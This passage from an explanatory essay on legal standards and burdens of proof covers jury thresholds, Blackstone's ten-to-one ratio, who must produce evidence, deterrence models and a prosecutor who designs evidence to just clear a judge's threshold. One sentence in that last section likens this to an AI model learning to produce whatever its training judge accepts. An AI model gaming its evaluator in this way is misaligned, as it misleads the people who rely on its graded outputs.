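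The likelihood ratio needed to convict, L, is therefore 10 divided by the prior odds. In the bell-curve model, the likelihood ratio at a score x is the height of the guilty curve there divided by the height of the innocent curve, which works out as e raised to the power d′x − d′²/2. Setting this equal to L and solving for x gives the cutoff:

x = d′/2 + ln(L)/d′

In a court where d′ is 2 and half of 1,000 defendants are guilty, the prior odds are 1, so L is 10. The natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.30, so the cutoff is 1 + 2.30/2 = 2.15. About 1.6% of the innocent curve lies above 2.15, so the jury convicts about 8 of the 500 innocent defendants. About 56% of the guilty curve lies below 2.15, so the jury acquits about 280 of the 500 guilty ones.

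The table repeats the calculation for two other courts. Each court tries 1,000 defendants and applies the same 91% threshold.

| Separation and base rate | Cutoff | False acquittals | False convictions | False acquittals per false conviction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d′ = 2, 50% guilty | 2.15 | 280 | 8 | 36 |
| d′ = 2, 80% guilty | 1.46 | 235 | 14 | 16 |
| d′ = 1, 99% guilty | −1.79 | 3 | 10 | 0.3 |

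None of the courts produces Blackstone's ratio. Where 99% of defendants are guilty, the jury starts out more than 91% sure of guilt, so it convicts unless the evidence points strongly towards innocence, which it rarely does when d′ is only 1. In that case, the jury convicts 997 of the 1,000 defendants, including nearly all of the ten innocent ones.

This last result assumes that jurors know the base rate and start from it, but the presumption of innocence is meant to stop them from treating the fact that someone is on trial as evidence of guilt. If they started from even odds, they would require a likelihood ratio of 10 and would almost never convict an innocent person, but they would acquit about 955 of the 990 guilty defendants. A defender of the presumption can therefore reject the example of a court that convicts nearly everyone, but DeKay's conclusion still holds because the error ratio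 has moved to the opposite extreme.

A lawmaker could also set the cutoff as a required strength of evidence, instead of leaving each jury to combine the evidence with its own starting odds. Kaplow (2024) argues that such likelihood ratio tests can clarify many legal standards, and notes that they are much more familiar in medicine than in law. With a fixed evidence cutoff, the shares of innocent defendants convicted and guilty defendants acquitted stay the same when the base rate of guilt changes, as long as the evidence is equally good. The numbers of mistaken convictions and acquittals still change, because the numbers of innocent and guilty defendants change.

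### Why a target ratio can mislead

Raising the threshold can add many more false acquittals than the false convictions it prevents. In the court where d′ is 2 and half of the defendants are guilty, a 50% threshold produces about 79 false convictions and 79 false acquittals. Raising it to 91% cuts false convictions to about 8 but increases false acquittals to about 280. At 99%, the court averages less than one false conviction but acquits about 451 of the 500 guilty defendants.

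To reduce both errors, the court needs better evidence or a better way of judging it. If d′ rises from 2 to 3 while the threshold stays at 91%, false acquittals fall from 280 to 116 and false convictions from 8 to 6. At a fixed threshold, though, better evidence can increase false convictions. When d′ is 1, the same court convicts hardly anyone, making about one false conviction and 482 false acquittals. Raising d′ to 2 cuts false acquittals to 280 but raises false convictions to 8. If the court also raised the threshold until false convictions fell back to about one, false acquittals would still drop from 482 to 394.

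A court that aims for a particular ratio of errors can do more harm. With d′ at 2 and half of the defendants guilty, the jury would have to lower its threshold from 91% to about 82% to produce Blackstone's ten to one. It would then make about 201 false acquittals and 20 false convictions, which is about 80 fewer false acquittals but 12 more false convictions than at 91%. If each false conviction is as bad as ten false acquittals, the 12 added convictions do as much harm as 120 false acquittals, which outweighs the 80 avoided. DeKay therefore blames the wish for a certain error ratio, not the use of probability thresholds.

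A worse court can also reach the ten-to-one target. If d′ is 1, a suitable cutoff produces about 343 false acquittals and 34 false convictions. The court with a d′ of 2 and a 91% threshold misses the target, with a ratio of 36 to one, but makes fewer errors of both kinds.

*Conditions under which random acquittal is better than acquitting the guilty* shows mathematically that, under certain conditions, rules that accept more false acquittals to avoid false convictions do worse than acquitting defendants at random, and even convict more innocent people. Suppose a new rule is added to the court with 280 false acquittals. The court convicts about 220 guilty people and 8 innocent ones, so acquitting some of them at random would free about 28 guilty people for each innocent one. If the new rule freed 40 guilty people for each innocent one, it would do worse than random acquittal. Raising the cutoff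 avoids this in the bell-curve model because it frees the people with the weakest evidence against them, but a rule that excludes some kind of evidence for other reasons might not avoid it. The same analysis also gives an upper limit on the Blackstone ratio, under one interpretation of the ratio.

American courts still endorse particular ratios of errors. Pi, Parisi and Luppi (2020) find it curious that judges avoid defining reasonable doubt but readily quote precise ratios. *Blackstone’s Ratio in contemporary jurisprudence*, William Cullerne Bown's annotated bibliography for Quantitative Jurisprudence, reports that the ratios Volokh found in state courts ran from 1 in Florida to 100 in Oklahoma. Pi and colleagues want courts to tell jurors to convict only if their certainty exceeds a stated percentage, because people differ widely in what they take reasonable doubt to mean. A stated percentage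 might make verdicts more consistent, but it would not by itself produce the ratio of errors that a court had endorsed.

The legal scholar Daniel Epps, whom Quantitative Jurisprudence quotes, thinks nobody should take the number literally, because the actual ratio can't be measured. He reads it as shorthand for a duty to reduce false convictions even if that means more errors overall, and argues that this principle has had a bad influence on criminal justice. Others, including Laudan, have proposed different ratios. *The Blackstone ratio, modified*, which the *Journal of Theoretical Politics* published online in December 2025, starts from the conventional wisdom about the maxim among lawyers, judges and academics.

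### An error rate needs a denominator

A court's "3% false conviction rate" could mean that it convicts 3% of the innocent people it tries, or that 3% of the people it convicts are innocent. Both rates count false convictions, but the first divides them by the number of innocent defendants and the second by the number of convictions.

| Separation and base rate | Share of innocent defendants convicted | Share of convictions that are false |
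|---|---|---|
| d′ = 2, 50% guilty | 1.6% | 3.5% |
| d′ = 2, 80% guilty | 7.2% | 2.5% |
| d′ = 1, 99% guilty | 96% | 1.0% |

The two measures rank these courts in opposite orders. The court that convicts nearly every innocent defendant has the smallest share of false convictions because it tries so few innocent people. The share of convictions that are false is the right measure for deciding how far to trust a conviction. An innocent person about to stand trial would care about the share of innocent defendants the court convicts.

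A probability threshold limits only one of these shares. If jurors judge probabilities accurately and convict only above 91%, at most about 9% of convictions can be false. The threshold sets no comparable limit on the share of innocent defendants they convict, as the 96% in the table shows.

*A Bayesian Model of the Litigation Game (2015)* contains a simpler example, in which courts find 10% of innocent defendants liable and the party bringing the case wins 82% of the time. If courts also wrongly clear 10% of guilty defendants, then 90 of every 100 defendants are guilty. Courts find 81 of those 90 liable, along with one of the ten innocent defendants. Only 1 in 82 findings of liability, or about 1.2%, is therefore wrong, even though courts find 10% of innocent defendants liable.

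When true claims are rare, the difference is reversed. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure (2025)* describes systems that flag people who match a suspicious combination of attributes. Suppose one person in a million is a real target, and the system flags every target but also one innocent person in 10,000. It will flag about 100 innocent people for every target, so a flagged person has only about a 1% chance of being a target. Concluding from the low false positive rate that a flagged person is probably guilty is the prosecutor's fallacy, which the prosecutor committed in *Collins*. A standard DNA profile has only around a one-in-a-trillion chance of matching by coincidence, so with the same prior odds of one in a million, a match would give odds of about a million to one that the suspect is the source.

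Anyone who knows the numbers of correct and mistaken verdicts can convert the share of acquittals that are wrong into the false acquittal rate, which is the share of people who should have been convicted but were acquitted. The French mathematician Siméon Denis Poisson estimated these numbers for one class of crimes in a nineteenth-century study, now available as *English Translation of Poisson's "Recherches sur la probabilité des jugements" (2019)*. Fewer than 2 of 3,355 convictions were mistaken by his estimate, and about 159 of 2,205 acquittals, or 7%, should have been convictions. Dividing the same 159 by the roughly 3,512 people who should have been convicted gives a false acquittal rate of 4.5%.

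Poisson had to infer these numbers from a mathematical model because court records do not show who was guilty. Psychologists can test such inferences in experiments where they know who is guilty. *Estimating the proportion of guilty suspects and posterior probability of guilt* fitted signal-detection models to police-lineup data from 13 experiments and compared the estimated proportion of guilty suspects with the true one.

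In forensic science, researchers sometimes report only one of the two errors. Firearms examiners compare marks on bullets and cartridge cases to decide whether they came from a particular gun. A false match can help convict an innocent person, while a false elimination (a false negative), which wrongly rules the gun out, can help a guilty person escape. *The Neglected Error (2024)* examined 28 studies of how accurate these comparisons are and found that 20% gave no false negative rate because they did not separate the two kinds of error. Another 35% either did not report errors or had none. Without both rates, a reader cannot tell whether examiners made few false matches because they were skilled or because they were reluctant to declare a match.

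Even a complete set of rates may not apply to real cases. *The Neglected Error* notes that examiners answer "inconclusive" far more often in studies than in casework. An examiner who declines to decide the hard comparisons in a study avoids errors they might make in casework.

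## Deciding which side must produce the proof

The signal-detection model takes the evidence in each case as given. In an American lawsuit, the court usually sees only what the parties choose to present, and they choose with the verdict in mind. The burden of production affects that choice because it determines which side loses an issue if neither presents evidence on it. In *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, Hay and Spier (1997) argue that who carries this burden is a separate question from how sure the court must be.

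The standard of proof does not settle which side must produce the evidence. Even if a plaintiff has to show that a claim is more likely true than not, the plaintiff can win when nobody presents anything. Hay and Spier give the example of a videotape, accepted by everyone as genuine, that shows whether the defendant was careless. Both parties know what is on it but the court does not, and both expect the court to rule for the plaintiff if nobody plays it. A careful defendant would therefore play the tape, so if nobody does, the court can conclude that the defendant was careless, whether the standard is 1% or 99%.

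Now suppose both parties expect the court to rule for the defendant if nobody plays the tape. A plaintiff with a good claim would play it, so if nobody does, the court can conclude that the defendant was careful. The conclusion the court can draw from an unplayed tape depends on which side had a reason to play it.

### Who presents evidence and who stays silent

Hay and Spier's model rests on several assumptions. Both sides have access to the same evidence and know what it shows. That evidence would satisfy the court's standard one way or the other. The court sees all of it or none of it, because if one party showed only the helpful parts, the other would supply the rest. Presenting the evidence costs money, but less than losing the issue would. The parties do not settle out of court.

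Suppose a patient sues her surgeon for malpractice and has the burden of proving that he was careless. The surgeon does best to stay silent whatever the patient does, because evidence that he was careless would not help him, and if the evidence shows that he was careful, he will win without presenting it. Knowing this, the patient presents the evidence if it shows carelessness and stays silent otherwise, since she would pay to present it and still lose.

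If the surgeon has the burden, the roles are reversed.

| | The surgeon was careless | The surgeon was careful |
|---|---|---|
| Patient has the burden | Patient presents the evidence and wins | Nobody presents anything and the surgeon wins |
| Surgeon has the burden | Nobody presents anything and the patient wins | Surgeon presents the evidence and wins |

The side that should win does so in all four cases. The burden only determines when somebody has to pay for proof, so a court that accepts these assumptions can assign the burden by comparing costs.

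### Finding the cheaper assignment

A patient with the burden pays for proof only when her claim is true, and a surgeon with the burden pays only when it is false. Hay and Spier's rule is therefore to put the burden on the plaintiff if:

probability the claim is true × plaintiff's cost of proof < probability the claim is false × defendant's cost of proof

Suppose producing proof would cost the patient 50 and the surgeon 20, because the surgeon has the records and knows who was in the operating theatre. In one case the operation failed, but this kind of operation often fails even when the surgeon is careful, so the court puts the chance of carelessness at 10%. In another case the surgeon left an instrument inside the patient, and the court puts the chance at 90%.

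| Chance of carelessness | Expected cost if the patient has the burden | Expected cost if the surgeon has the burden | Who should have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 × 50 = 5 | 0.9 × 20 = 18 | Patient |
| 90% | 0.9 × 50 = 45 | 0.1 × 20 = 2 | Surgeon |

In the first case, the patient should have the burden even though her proof costs more than twice as much, because she would provide it in only one case out of ten. Putting the burden on either side costs the same when the chance of carelessness is 2/7, or about 29%.

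An instrument left inside a patient raises the chance of carelessness from 10% to 90%, or the odds from 1:9 to 9:1, only if it is 81 times as likely after carelessness as after proper care. That likelihood ratio is plausible if careful surgeons almost never leave anything behind. But much weaker evidence is enough to shift the burden to the surgeon. With these costs, it should shift once the known facts are more than 3.6 times as likely after carelessness as after proper care.

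Hay and Spier use similar figures to explain why plaintiffs have the burden on most issues. If 90% of people comply with the law and proof costs plaintiffs 50% more than defendants, the defendant should have the burden only if the known facts are at least six times as likely after a violation as after compliance. Hay and Spier think the two sides' costs are often similar because discovery lets each party demand evidence from the other. But a patient who does not know which hospital files matter may have to search all of them, and the court should count that search as part of her cost of proof. Hay and Spier offer these conditions as a conjecture about ordinary lawsuits and do not measure how often they hold.

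### Shifting the burden with a presumption

Courts can move the burden by presuming a fact until the other side produces evidence against it. The instrument case is a standard example of *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". Under this doctrine, a defendant must produce evidence of care if that kind of accident usually results from negligence. Courts have applied it to exploding soft-drink bottles as well as to surgery.

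Some presumptions follow from the probabilities in Hay and Spier's rule. Courts presume that a letter reached its addressee, and that someone who has been missing without explanation for seven years is dead. Others follow from the costs. When goods are damaged in someone else's keeping, courts presume that the keeper was negligent, because the keeper can more easily find out what happened. A defendant who says he has repaid a debt must prove it, because he can produce a receipt more easily than the lender can prove that he didn't pay.

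Both factors can apply at once. In an American sex-discrimination case, if women show that their employer dismissed them but treated men in a similar position differently, the employer must produce evidence of another reason. The difference in treatment makes discrimination more likely, and the employer can more easily get evidence of its own motives.

The order in which a court hears the issues can also matter. Courts disagree about who should have the burden on contributory negligence, the defence that an injured plaintiff was careless too, and Hay and Spier suggest a reason. One careless party is often enough to cause an accident, so evidence that the defendant was careless makes it less likely that the plaintiff was too. A court that has already heard that evidence has more reason to make the defendant prove the plaintiff's carelessness. If the same witnesses testify about both parties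 together, the court lacks this information when it assigns the burden.

These arguments do not justify moving the burden of persuasion as well. *Allocating the Burden of Proof in Sales Litigation* (Stein, 1996) defends the distinction that the legal scholar James Bradley Thayer drew in 1890 between the burden of producing evidence and the burden of persuasion. Better access to evidence is a reason to make a party produce it, but once the evidence is before the court, the party no longer has that advantage. If the surgeon hands over all his records and they are ambiguous, his easy access to them is no reason for him to lose.

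Stein also repeats Vaughn Ball's warning about using base rates to assign the burden of persuasion. Suppose jurors start from a 10% chance that the surgeon was careless, then hear evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9, which makes the odds even. If the court breaks the tie in the surgeon's favour because carelessness is rare, it counts that rarity twice, since the jurors already allowed for it in their starting estimate. Hay and Spier avoid this problem by assuming that the evidence is decisive and so always overrides the probability the court used to assign the burden.

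### Why plaintiffs usually have the burden

The 10% figure in the malpractice example is harder to defend if the patient knows whether her claim is true. Hay points out in *Allocating the Burden of Proof* that a plaintiff who knows her claim is false, and expects a trial, has no reason to sue, because she would lose whoever had the burden. Every plaintiff who did sue would then have a good claim. All of them would have to pay for proof if plaintiffs had the burden, but nobody would pay if defendants had it, because no defendant would have anything useful to present. The usual argument for burdening plaintiffs, that it saves money, would then be a reason to burden defendants.

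Most parties can settle, and the side that has the burden of proof is in a weaker position in settlement talks. In Hay's example, a successful claim is worth 100 and proof costs either side 25. A defendant who has the burden would pay up to 25 to settle even a false claim, because disproving it would cost him that much, so plaintiffs would have a reason to bring false claims. If the plaintiff has the burden, the defendant can ignore a false claim, but a plaintiff with a true claim might accept as little as 75 to avoid paying for proof. The better choice therefore depends partly on how many claims are false.

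The other answer is that plaintiffs may not know whether their claims are good. Hay assumes that a party with the burden presents evidence only if the chance of success multiplied by the amount at stake is greater than the cost. If the patient thinks she has a 30% chance of winning 150, her expected gain is 45, so she will not spend 50 to pursue it. If the surgeon was in fact careless, the result is a false rejection. Uncertain defendants can make the same choice and lose cases they should have won. When such errors are possible, the court has to weigh the harm they do as well as the cost of proof.

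Hay tentatively concludes that the balance usually favours putting the burden on the plaintiff. Sanchirico, in *The Burden of Proof*, argues that it also matters who starts a lawsuit, because a plaintiff can set off an expensive process without initially paying all of its costs. Charging her the full amount would discourage wasteful suits, but it would also reduce what she receives when she deserves to win.

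### When one side knows more than the other

In the videotape example, the court can draw a firm conclusion from silence because it knows both parties have the tape. Shin (1994), in *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion*, studies an arbitrator who cannot check how much each side knows, so a silent party may be hiding bad news or may have no news. Shin derives a simple rule for the arbitrator and shows how it should change with how well informed each side is.

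Suppose careful surgeons can prove their care in 90% of cases, and patients of careless surgeons can prove the carelessness in 20%. Presenting evidence is free, so each side presents any proof that helps it. The court then hears no proof in 80% of cases where the surgeon was careless and 10% of cases where he was careful. Silence is therefore eight times as likely after carelessness as after proper care.

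If the chance of carelessness was 20% at the start, silence raises it to 67%, so the patient would win on a preponderance of the evidence without producing any proof. If patients were the better-informed side, with the two percentages reversed, silence would lower the chance to about 3%.

This weakens Hay and Spier's claim that the burden and the standard are independent. In their model silence is conclusive, so any standard gives the same answer. When silence only raises the probability of the patient's claim to 67%, the patient meets the preponderance standard but not the clear and convincing standard, if that requires about 75%. A court then needs to know the standard before it can decide who should lose when neither side presents evidence. *Preponderance of Evidence* reaches a related conclusion about negligence cases, where the best assignment of the burden follows from the principle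 behind the standard if we ignore litigation costs.

Demougin and Fluet (2007), in *Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives*, model a case in which both parties have one file of evidence and each may or may not have a second. Their aim is to encourage people to take care, not to save money on proof. In one of their examples, the first file points slightly towards proper care, with a likelihood ratio of 0.9 for carelessness. If the defendant has the second file 80% of the time and the plaintiff 60%, its absence raises the ratio to about 1.2, so the defendant should have the burden of producing it. If the percentages are reversed, the ratio falls to about 0.65 and the plaintiff should have the burden.

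Demougin and Fluet also find that expectations about how a court will rule can be self-fulfilling. If everyone expects the court to rule for the patient on the first file alone, a surgeon with a helpful second file will produce it. Its absence then suggests that he was careless, and the court is right to rule for the patient. If everyone expects the court to rule for the surgeon, he has no reason to produce the second file even when it would help him. Its absence is then much weaker evidence of carelessness, and the court can be right to rule for him.

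Both patterns can satisfy the preponderance standard, but one may encourage care better than the other. A legislature or higher court can select the better one by announcing who has the burden. Hay and Spier had noted in their simpler model that a burden rule can determine which equilibrium occurs, an equilibrium being a pattern of behaviour in which no party gains by changing course alone.

Lawyers can make a party's silence harder to interpret. Che and Severinov (2017), in *Disclosure and Legal Advice*, find that a lawyer's expertise has no effect on the outcome if lawyers always disclose everything favourable. But a lawyer can help a client by credibly advising them to withhold some favourable evidence, in which case a court would be wrong to treat everything withheld as damaging.

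### When one side can afford to keep going

In Hay and Spier's model, the parties know what the evidence shows before they pay to present it. In practice, a party may have to pay for an expert report or a search of the files without knowing whom the results will help. *The War of Information* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2012) models a contest of this kind between two political campaigns, which supply costly information to voters until both stop. In a draft of the paper, Pesendorfer (2006) applied the model to trials.

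In the version of the model where neither side knows at first who is right, only the side that is behind pays for more information, since the side that is ahead would be happy to stop. Each side gives up when the fact-finder is sure enough that its opponent is right. The side with lower costs holds out longer. It also wins more often, partly because its opponent is discouraged and gives up sooner.

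Uneven costs can make verdicts much less accurate. Suppose each side starts with an even chance of being right and gives up once the fact-finder is 75% sure that the other side is right. The verdict is then correct 75% of the time. Now suppose a hospital holds out until the fact-finder is 95% sure that the patient is right, while the patient gives up once the fact-finder is 55% sure that the hospital is right. According to the model's formula, the hospital wins 90% of the cases, and the verdict is correct only 59% of the time because most trials end before the fact-finder has learned much.

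Pesendorfer finds that the most informative trial favours the side with higher costs. If both sides are equally likely to be right at the start, the high-cost side wins more often under the best rule. The hospital in the example, which has lower costs, would lose unless the fact-finder was more than 50% sure that it was right. It would therefore be losing more often on the evidence presented so far, and would have to pay for a larger share of the evidence.

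This "burden of proof" is a threshold for the verdict, so it is closer to a standard of proof than to Hay and Spier's burden. When the chances are even, both models still put more of the work of proof on the side that can get evidence more cheaply. Hay and Spier do this to spend less on proof, while Pesendorfer does it to make the trial more accurate. If proof would cost the patient 50 and the surgeon 20, the expected cost under Hay and Spier's rule is 25 when the patient has the burden and 10 when the surgeon has it. If the chance of carelessness were 10%, Hay and Spier would burden the patient despite the patient's higher cost of proof. Pesendorfer's result does not cover that case because it assumes even chances at the start.

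### Effects on behaviour before the lawsuit

The way courts assign the burden of proof may affect how careful a surgeon is before anyone sues. Sanchirico (2008), in *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens*, treats litigation as a way to influence such behaviour. The paper finds that a party has the strongest incentive to behave well when the other side has the burden of proof in disputes over that party's conduct. The patient should therefore have to prove that the surgeon was careless, and the surgeon should have to prove any claim that the patient was careless too.

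Sanchirico notes that the law usually follows this pattern. In an accident case, the plaintiff must prove the defendant's negligence, and the defendant typically must prove the plaintiff's. In a contract case, the plaintiff must prove that the defendant did not perform, and a defendant who blames the plaintiff's failure to perform must prove that failure. *Res ipsa loquitur* is an exception because it makes the surgeon produce evidence about his own conduct.

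Hay and Spier find that moving the burden from one side to the other does not change whether people take care, provided that the law requires only precautions worth their cost and the model's other assumptions hold. Suppose an injury does 1,000 of harm and happens in 10% of operations by a careless surgeon and 1% of operations by a careful one. Care costs the surgeon 40 and prevents 90 of expected harm. If the patient has the burden, a careless surgeon expects to pay 100 in damages, so he prefers to spend 40 on care. If the surgeon has the burden and proof costs him 20, he expects to spend 40.20 when he is careful, because he needs the proof only in the 1% of operations that cause injury. Carelessness still costs him 100, so he takes care in both cases.

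The surgeon's advantage from being careful falls slightly, from 60 to 59.80, because a careful surgeon sometimes has to pay to prove that she took care. The drop would be larger if careful operations often ended in injury or if proof were expensive, and a surgeon for whom care was barely worthwhile might then decide against taking it.

Putting the burden on the patient can weaken the surgeon's incentive to take care too. If proof costs her more than she expects to win, she will not sue, and a careless surgeon pays nothing. A court that wants to encourage care therefore has to consider whether patients can afford to prove their claims before it gives them the burden.

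### Courts that gather their own evidence

In a purely inquisitorial system, the court investigates the facts itself. It needs no burden of production because neither party can lose by failing to bring evidence. It still needs a standard of proof because its investigation may leave it unsure what happened.

An inquisitorial court may also spend more. The patient in the first malpractice case knows what the evidence shows and pays for proof only if it supports her, at an expected cost of 5. A court without that knowledge has to investigate every time. By Hay and Spier's reasoning, the court would save money only if each investigation cost less than 5, a tenth of what proof costs the patient. They add that an adversarial trial may raise the patient's costs, for example if the surgeon's lawyers present unreliable evidence that she has to refute.

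*Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) compares the two systems by how much the decision-maker learns. Shin finds that the adversarial procedure is better even if an investigating arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as the two parties. It is better because the decision-maker can assign the burden of proof and learn from how the parties respond.

Real courts mix the two systems. In civil cases in countries such as Germany, the parties supply most of the evidence, but the judge is usually more active than an American judge. Demougin and Fluet describe how a German judge may warn a party that it is likely to lose unless it produces something more convincing. The warning places the burden on that party, as a burden rule would, but the judge gives it after seeing some of the evidence. In their model, a judge who can give such warnings and who follows the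 ordinary rules of evidence and the preponderance standard puts the burden where it best encourages care, without needing a general rule for assigning it.

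## Allowing for parties who adapt to the rule

People respond to the standard of proof as well as to the burden. A doctor may refuse to perform a risky operation because a court might mistake bad luck for carelessness, and a prosecutor may choose forensic tests with the judge's threshold in mind. The signal-detection model leaves out both responses, so its predictions can be wrong once people learn that the standard has changed.

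### Deterring harm without discouraging harmless conduct

Kaplow (2012), in *On the Optimal Burden of Proof*, chooses the standard by its effect on what people do before anyone takes them to court. In his model, some people have a chance to do something harmful, and others to do something harmless that looks similar. For example, a company might cut prices to drive out a rival or to promote a new product. Officials investigate a fraction of these acts without knowing at first which are harmful. A court then imposes a penalty if the evidence is stronger than some cutoff.

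People go ahead with an act if it is worth more to them than the penalty multiplied by their chance of receiving it. A lower cutoff raises that chance for everyone, so it deters some harmful acts but also discourages some harmless ones, an effect Kaplow calls chilling. When someone gives up a harmful act, society avoids the harm but loses whatever the act was worth to that person. Discouraging a harmless act also loses that value, without preventing any harm.

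Suppose the penalty is 1,000, and that 30% of harmful acts and 10% of harmless ones lead to it. People will then do a harmful act only if it is worth more than 300 to them, and a harmless one only if it is worth more than 100. Lowering the cutoff slightly would raise the two percentages to 32% and 11%, which would deter harmful acts worth between 300 and 320 and harmless acts worth between 100 and 110. If there are 40 such harmful acts, each doing 500 of harm, society gains about 40 × (500 − 310) = 7,600. If there are 60 such harmless acts, it loses about 60 × 105 = 6,300, so the court should lower the cutoff. If there are 80, the loss is about 8,400, and the court should leave the cutoff unchanged.

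At the best cutoff, the gain and the loss from a further small change are equal:

harmful acts deterred × (harm − benefit to the offender) = harmless acts discouraged × benefit to the person

Kaplan's rule compares the probability that the defendant is guilty with a threshold, but that probability does not appear in this equation. That probability depends partly on the many defendants who would have acted wherever the court put the cutoff. Since moving the cutoff slightly would not change what they do, they have no bearing on where it should be. Kaplow shows that, at the best cutoff, a defendant against whom the evidence is only just sufficient could have almost any probability of guilt.

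Counting the offender's benefit makes sense for a price cut but seems odd for a theft. Leaving it out of the example would raise the gain to 40 × 500 = 20,000 and strengthen the case for a lower cutoff. A more practical difficulty is that lawmakers would have to know how many people are close to changing their minds. Kaplow, in *Burden of proof*, accepts that such quantities are hard to find out but does not think the traditional maxims are a good substitute. Doctors deciding on surgery consider what the operation would do for a sick patient and to a healthy one, as well as how likely the patient is to be ill. They would not ask only whether illness is more likely than not, or rely on a maxim that it is better to leave ten sick people untreated than to operate on one healthy person.

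### How a stricter standard can punish more innocent people

Suppose people carry out 500 harmless acts of some kind, and courts mistakenly punish 10% of them, making 50 errors. A stricter standard of proof cuts the share punished to 8%. Because the risk of punishment is lower, people carry out 700 of the acts, and the courts make 56 errors. In general, errors increase if a 1% fall in the expected penalty leads to more than a 1% rise in the number of harmless acts. In this example, errors increase if people carry out more than 625 acts.

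Under the stricter standard, everyone who carries out a harmless act faces a lower risk of a mistaken penalty than before, and people carry out the 200 additional acts because they consider them worth that risk. A lawmaker who looked only at the increase in mistaken penalties would wrongly conclude that the change had hurt innocent people.

A stricter standard can also make a defendant at the cutoff less likely to be guilty, even though the evidence has to be stronger. Under a very lax standard, people might give up nearly all the harmless acts that could land them in court, so almost every defendant would be guilty. When the standard is raised, people resume these acts, and some of them end up in court.

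Murder and car theft work differently, because police usually start looking for a suspect only after the crime. If a stricter standard leads to more crime, police have more occasions to suspect the wrong person. Suppose there are 10,000 crimes, each with a 1% chance that a court will convict an innocent person, so there are 100 false convictions. If a stricter standard cuts that chance to 0.9% but crime rises to 12,000, there will be 108. Innocent people then face a higher risk without having chosen to do anything. Crime would have to rise by more than 11% to cancel out the lower risk per crime, and we cannot tell from Kaplow's model whether it would.

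### How mistakes affect deterrence

Some economists leave out harmless acts and assume that people choose only whether to offend. *Better that ten guilty persons escape* (Rizzolli and Saraceno, 2011) uses such a model and assumes that police are equally likely to arrest offenders and non-offenders. Someone deciding whether to offend compares the chance of conviction if they offend with the chance if they don't. If courts convict 80% of guilty defendants and 5% of innocent ones, offending adds 75 percentage points to the risk of conviction after an arrest. Raising the rate of either false acquittals or false convictions by five points would reduce that difference to 70, so equal increases in the two error rates weaken deterrence equally.

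The standard that makes this difference largest deters the most crime. Take the earlier court in which d′ is 2 and half the defendants are guilty. With a 50% threshold, it convicts 84% of guilty defendants and 16% of innocent ones, a difference of 68 points. With a 91% threshold, it convicts 44% and 1.6%, a difference of 42 points, so the stricter standard deters less crime.

Demougin and Fluet argue in *Deterrence vs Judicial Error* that the civil standard in common-law countries such as England and the United States may be justified as the one that gives people the strongest incentive to behave well. They reject the usual claim of legal scholars that it minimises the expected number of errors. Civil-law countries, including most of continental Europe, use a higher and less precise standard. Demougin and Fluet suggest that these countries give up some deterrence to avoid mistakes.

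Kaplow objects that the standard that deters most is not a preponderance of the evidence. At that standard's cutoff, a guilty defendant and an innocent one are equally likely to produce the evidence. If only 10% of defendants are guilty, such evidence leaves the probability of guilt at 10%. The two standards match only if the court ignores the base rate and starts from even odds. He also argues that the result gives little guidance when the rule could deter people from harmless acts.

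Criminal courts require much more proof than deterrence alone would justify. Rizzolli and Saraceno explain this by noting that prison costs the state money and makes the prisoner suffer. A false conviction adds to both, while a false acquittal avoids them. Making the standard slightly stricter than the one that deters most hardly affects crime, but courts punish fewer people. The best standard is therefore stricter than the one that deters most. How much stricter depends on the harm from crime and on the expense and suffering of punishment.

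In Kaplow's model, however, costly punishment can favour either a higher or a lower standard. A higher standard makes punishment less likely for each act, but it leads people to carry out more acts, both harmful and benign, so courts may punish more people in total. The results differ because Rizzolli and Saraceno start from a point where small changes in the standard barely affect crime, while Kaplow's best standard is usually at a point where such changes still affect it.

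Lando (2003), in *Prevention of Crime and the Optimal Standard of Proof in Criminal Law*, doubts that false convictions always weaken deterrence. If Smith decides not to steal Jones's car, there is usually no theft of that car to blame on him. A court might wrongly convict him of some other theft, but he would run that risk even if he stole the car. Lando therefore assumes that only false acquittals weaken deterrence for crimes such as theft, assault and murder. Speeding is different, because a driver who keeps to the limit can still be fined by mistake.

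Lando's formula for the standard works like Kaplan's, except that the loss from a false acquittal includes the extra crime that results from a weaker threat of punishment. He applied it to the sexual violation of women, using a survey that asked how many guilty people respondents would let go free to avoid one false conviction, and how many such crimes they would accept to avoid one. Counting the extra crime lowered the threshold from 92% to 67%, close to the 65% that Laudan proposed for serial offenders. For the threshold to fall that far, the loss from a false acquittal must rise nearly sixfold relative to the loss from a false conviction, so the result depends heavily on the answers to the second question and on Lando's estimate of how much crime punishment prevents.

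### A prosecutor who designs the investigation

A claimant can also adapt the evidence to the standard without lying or hiding anything. Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible, whether or not the defendants are guilty. He decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, and the law requires him to report everything he finds. The judge knows how he designed the investigation and why. She considers the two errors equally bad, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%.

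The judge and the prosecutor both know that 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty. If the prosecutor presented no evidence, the judge would acquit everyone. If he always found out the truth, she would convict only the 30 guilty defendants. He can get more convictions with a less accurate test.

Suppose 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, and the prosecutor can order either a DNA test or a blood-group test on blood the real offender left at the scene. If 43% of people have the offender's blood group, the blood-group test will match all 30 guilty defendants and about 30 of the 70 innocent ones. A defendant who matches then has a 50% chance of being guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts 60% of defendants, half of them innocent, even though she knows that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor chose the test to get convictions.

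The prosecutor aims exactly at the threshold because he gains nothing from stronger evidence. If a match made guilt 60% likely, he could choose a test that matched a few more innocent defendants, and the judge would still convict everyone who matched. He also has no reason to let the test clear a guilty defendant, since a match would add a conviction and slightly strengthen the evidence against everyone else who matched. A claimant who deals with the same court often enough could learn this strategy by trial and error, as an AI model can when its training rewards whatever its judge accepts.

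If the judge requires a higher probability of guilt, the prosecutor has to order a more accurate test. With 30 guilty defendants, the number of convictions is 30 divided by the threshold.

| Judge's threshold | Guilty defendants convicted, out of 30 | Innocent defendants convicted, out of 70 | Share of convictions that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 | 30 | 50% |
| 75% | 30 | 10 | 25% |
| 90% | 30 | 3.3 | 10% |
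| 99% | 30 | 0.3 | 1% |

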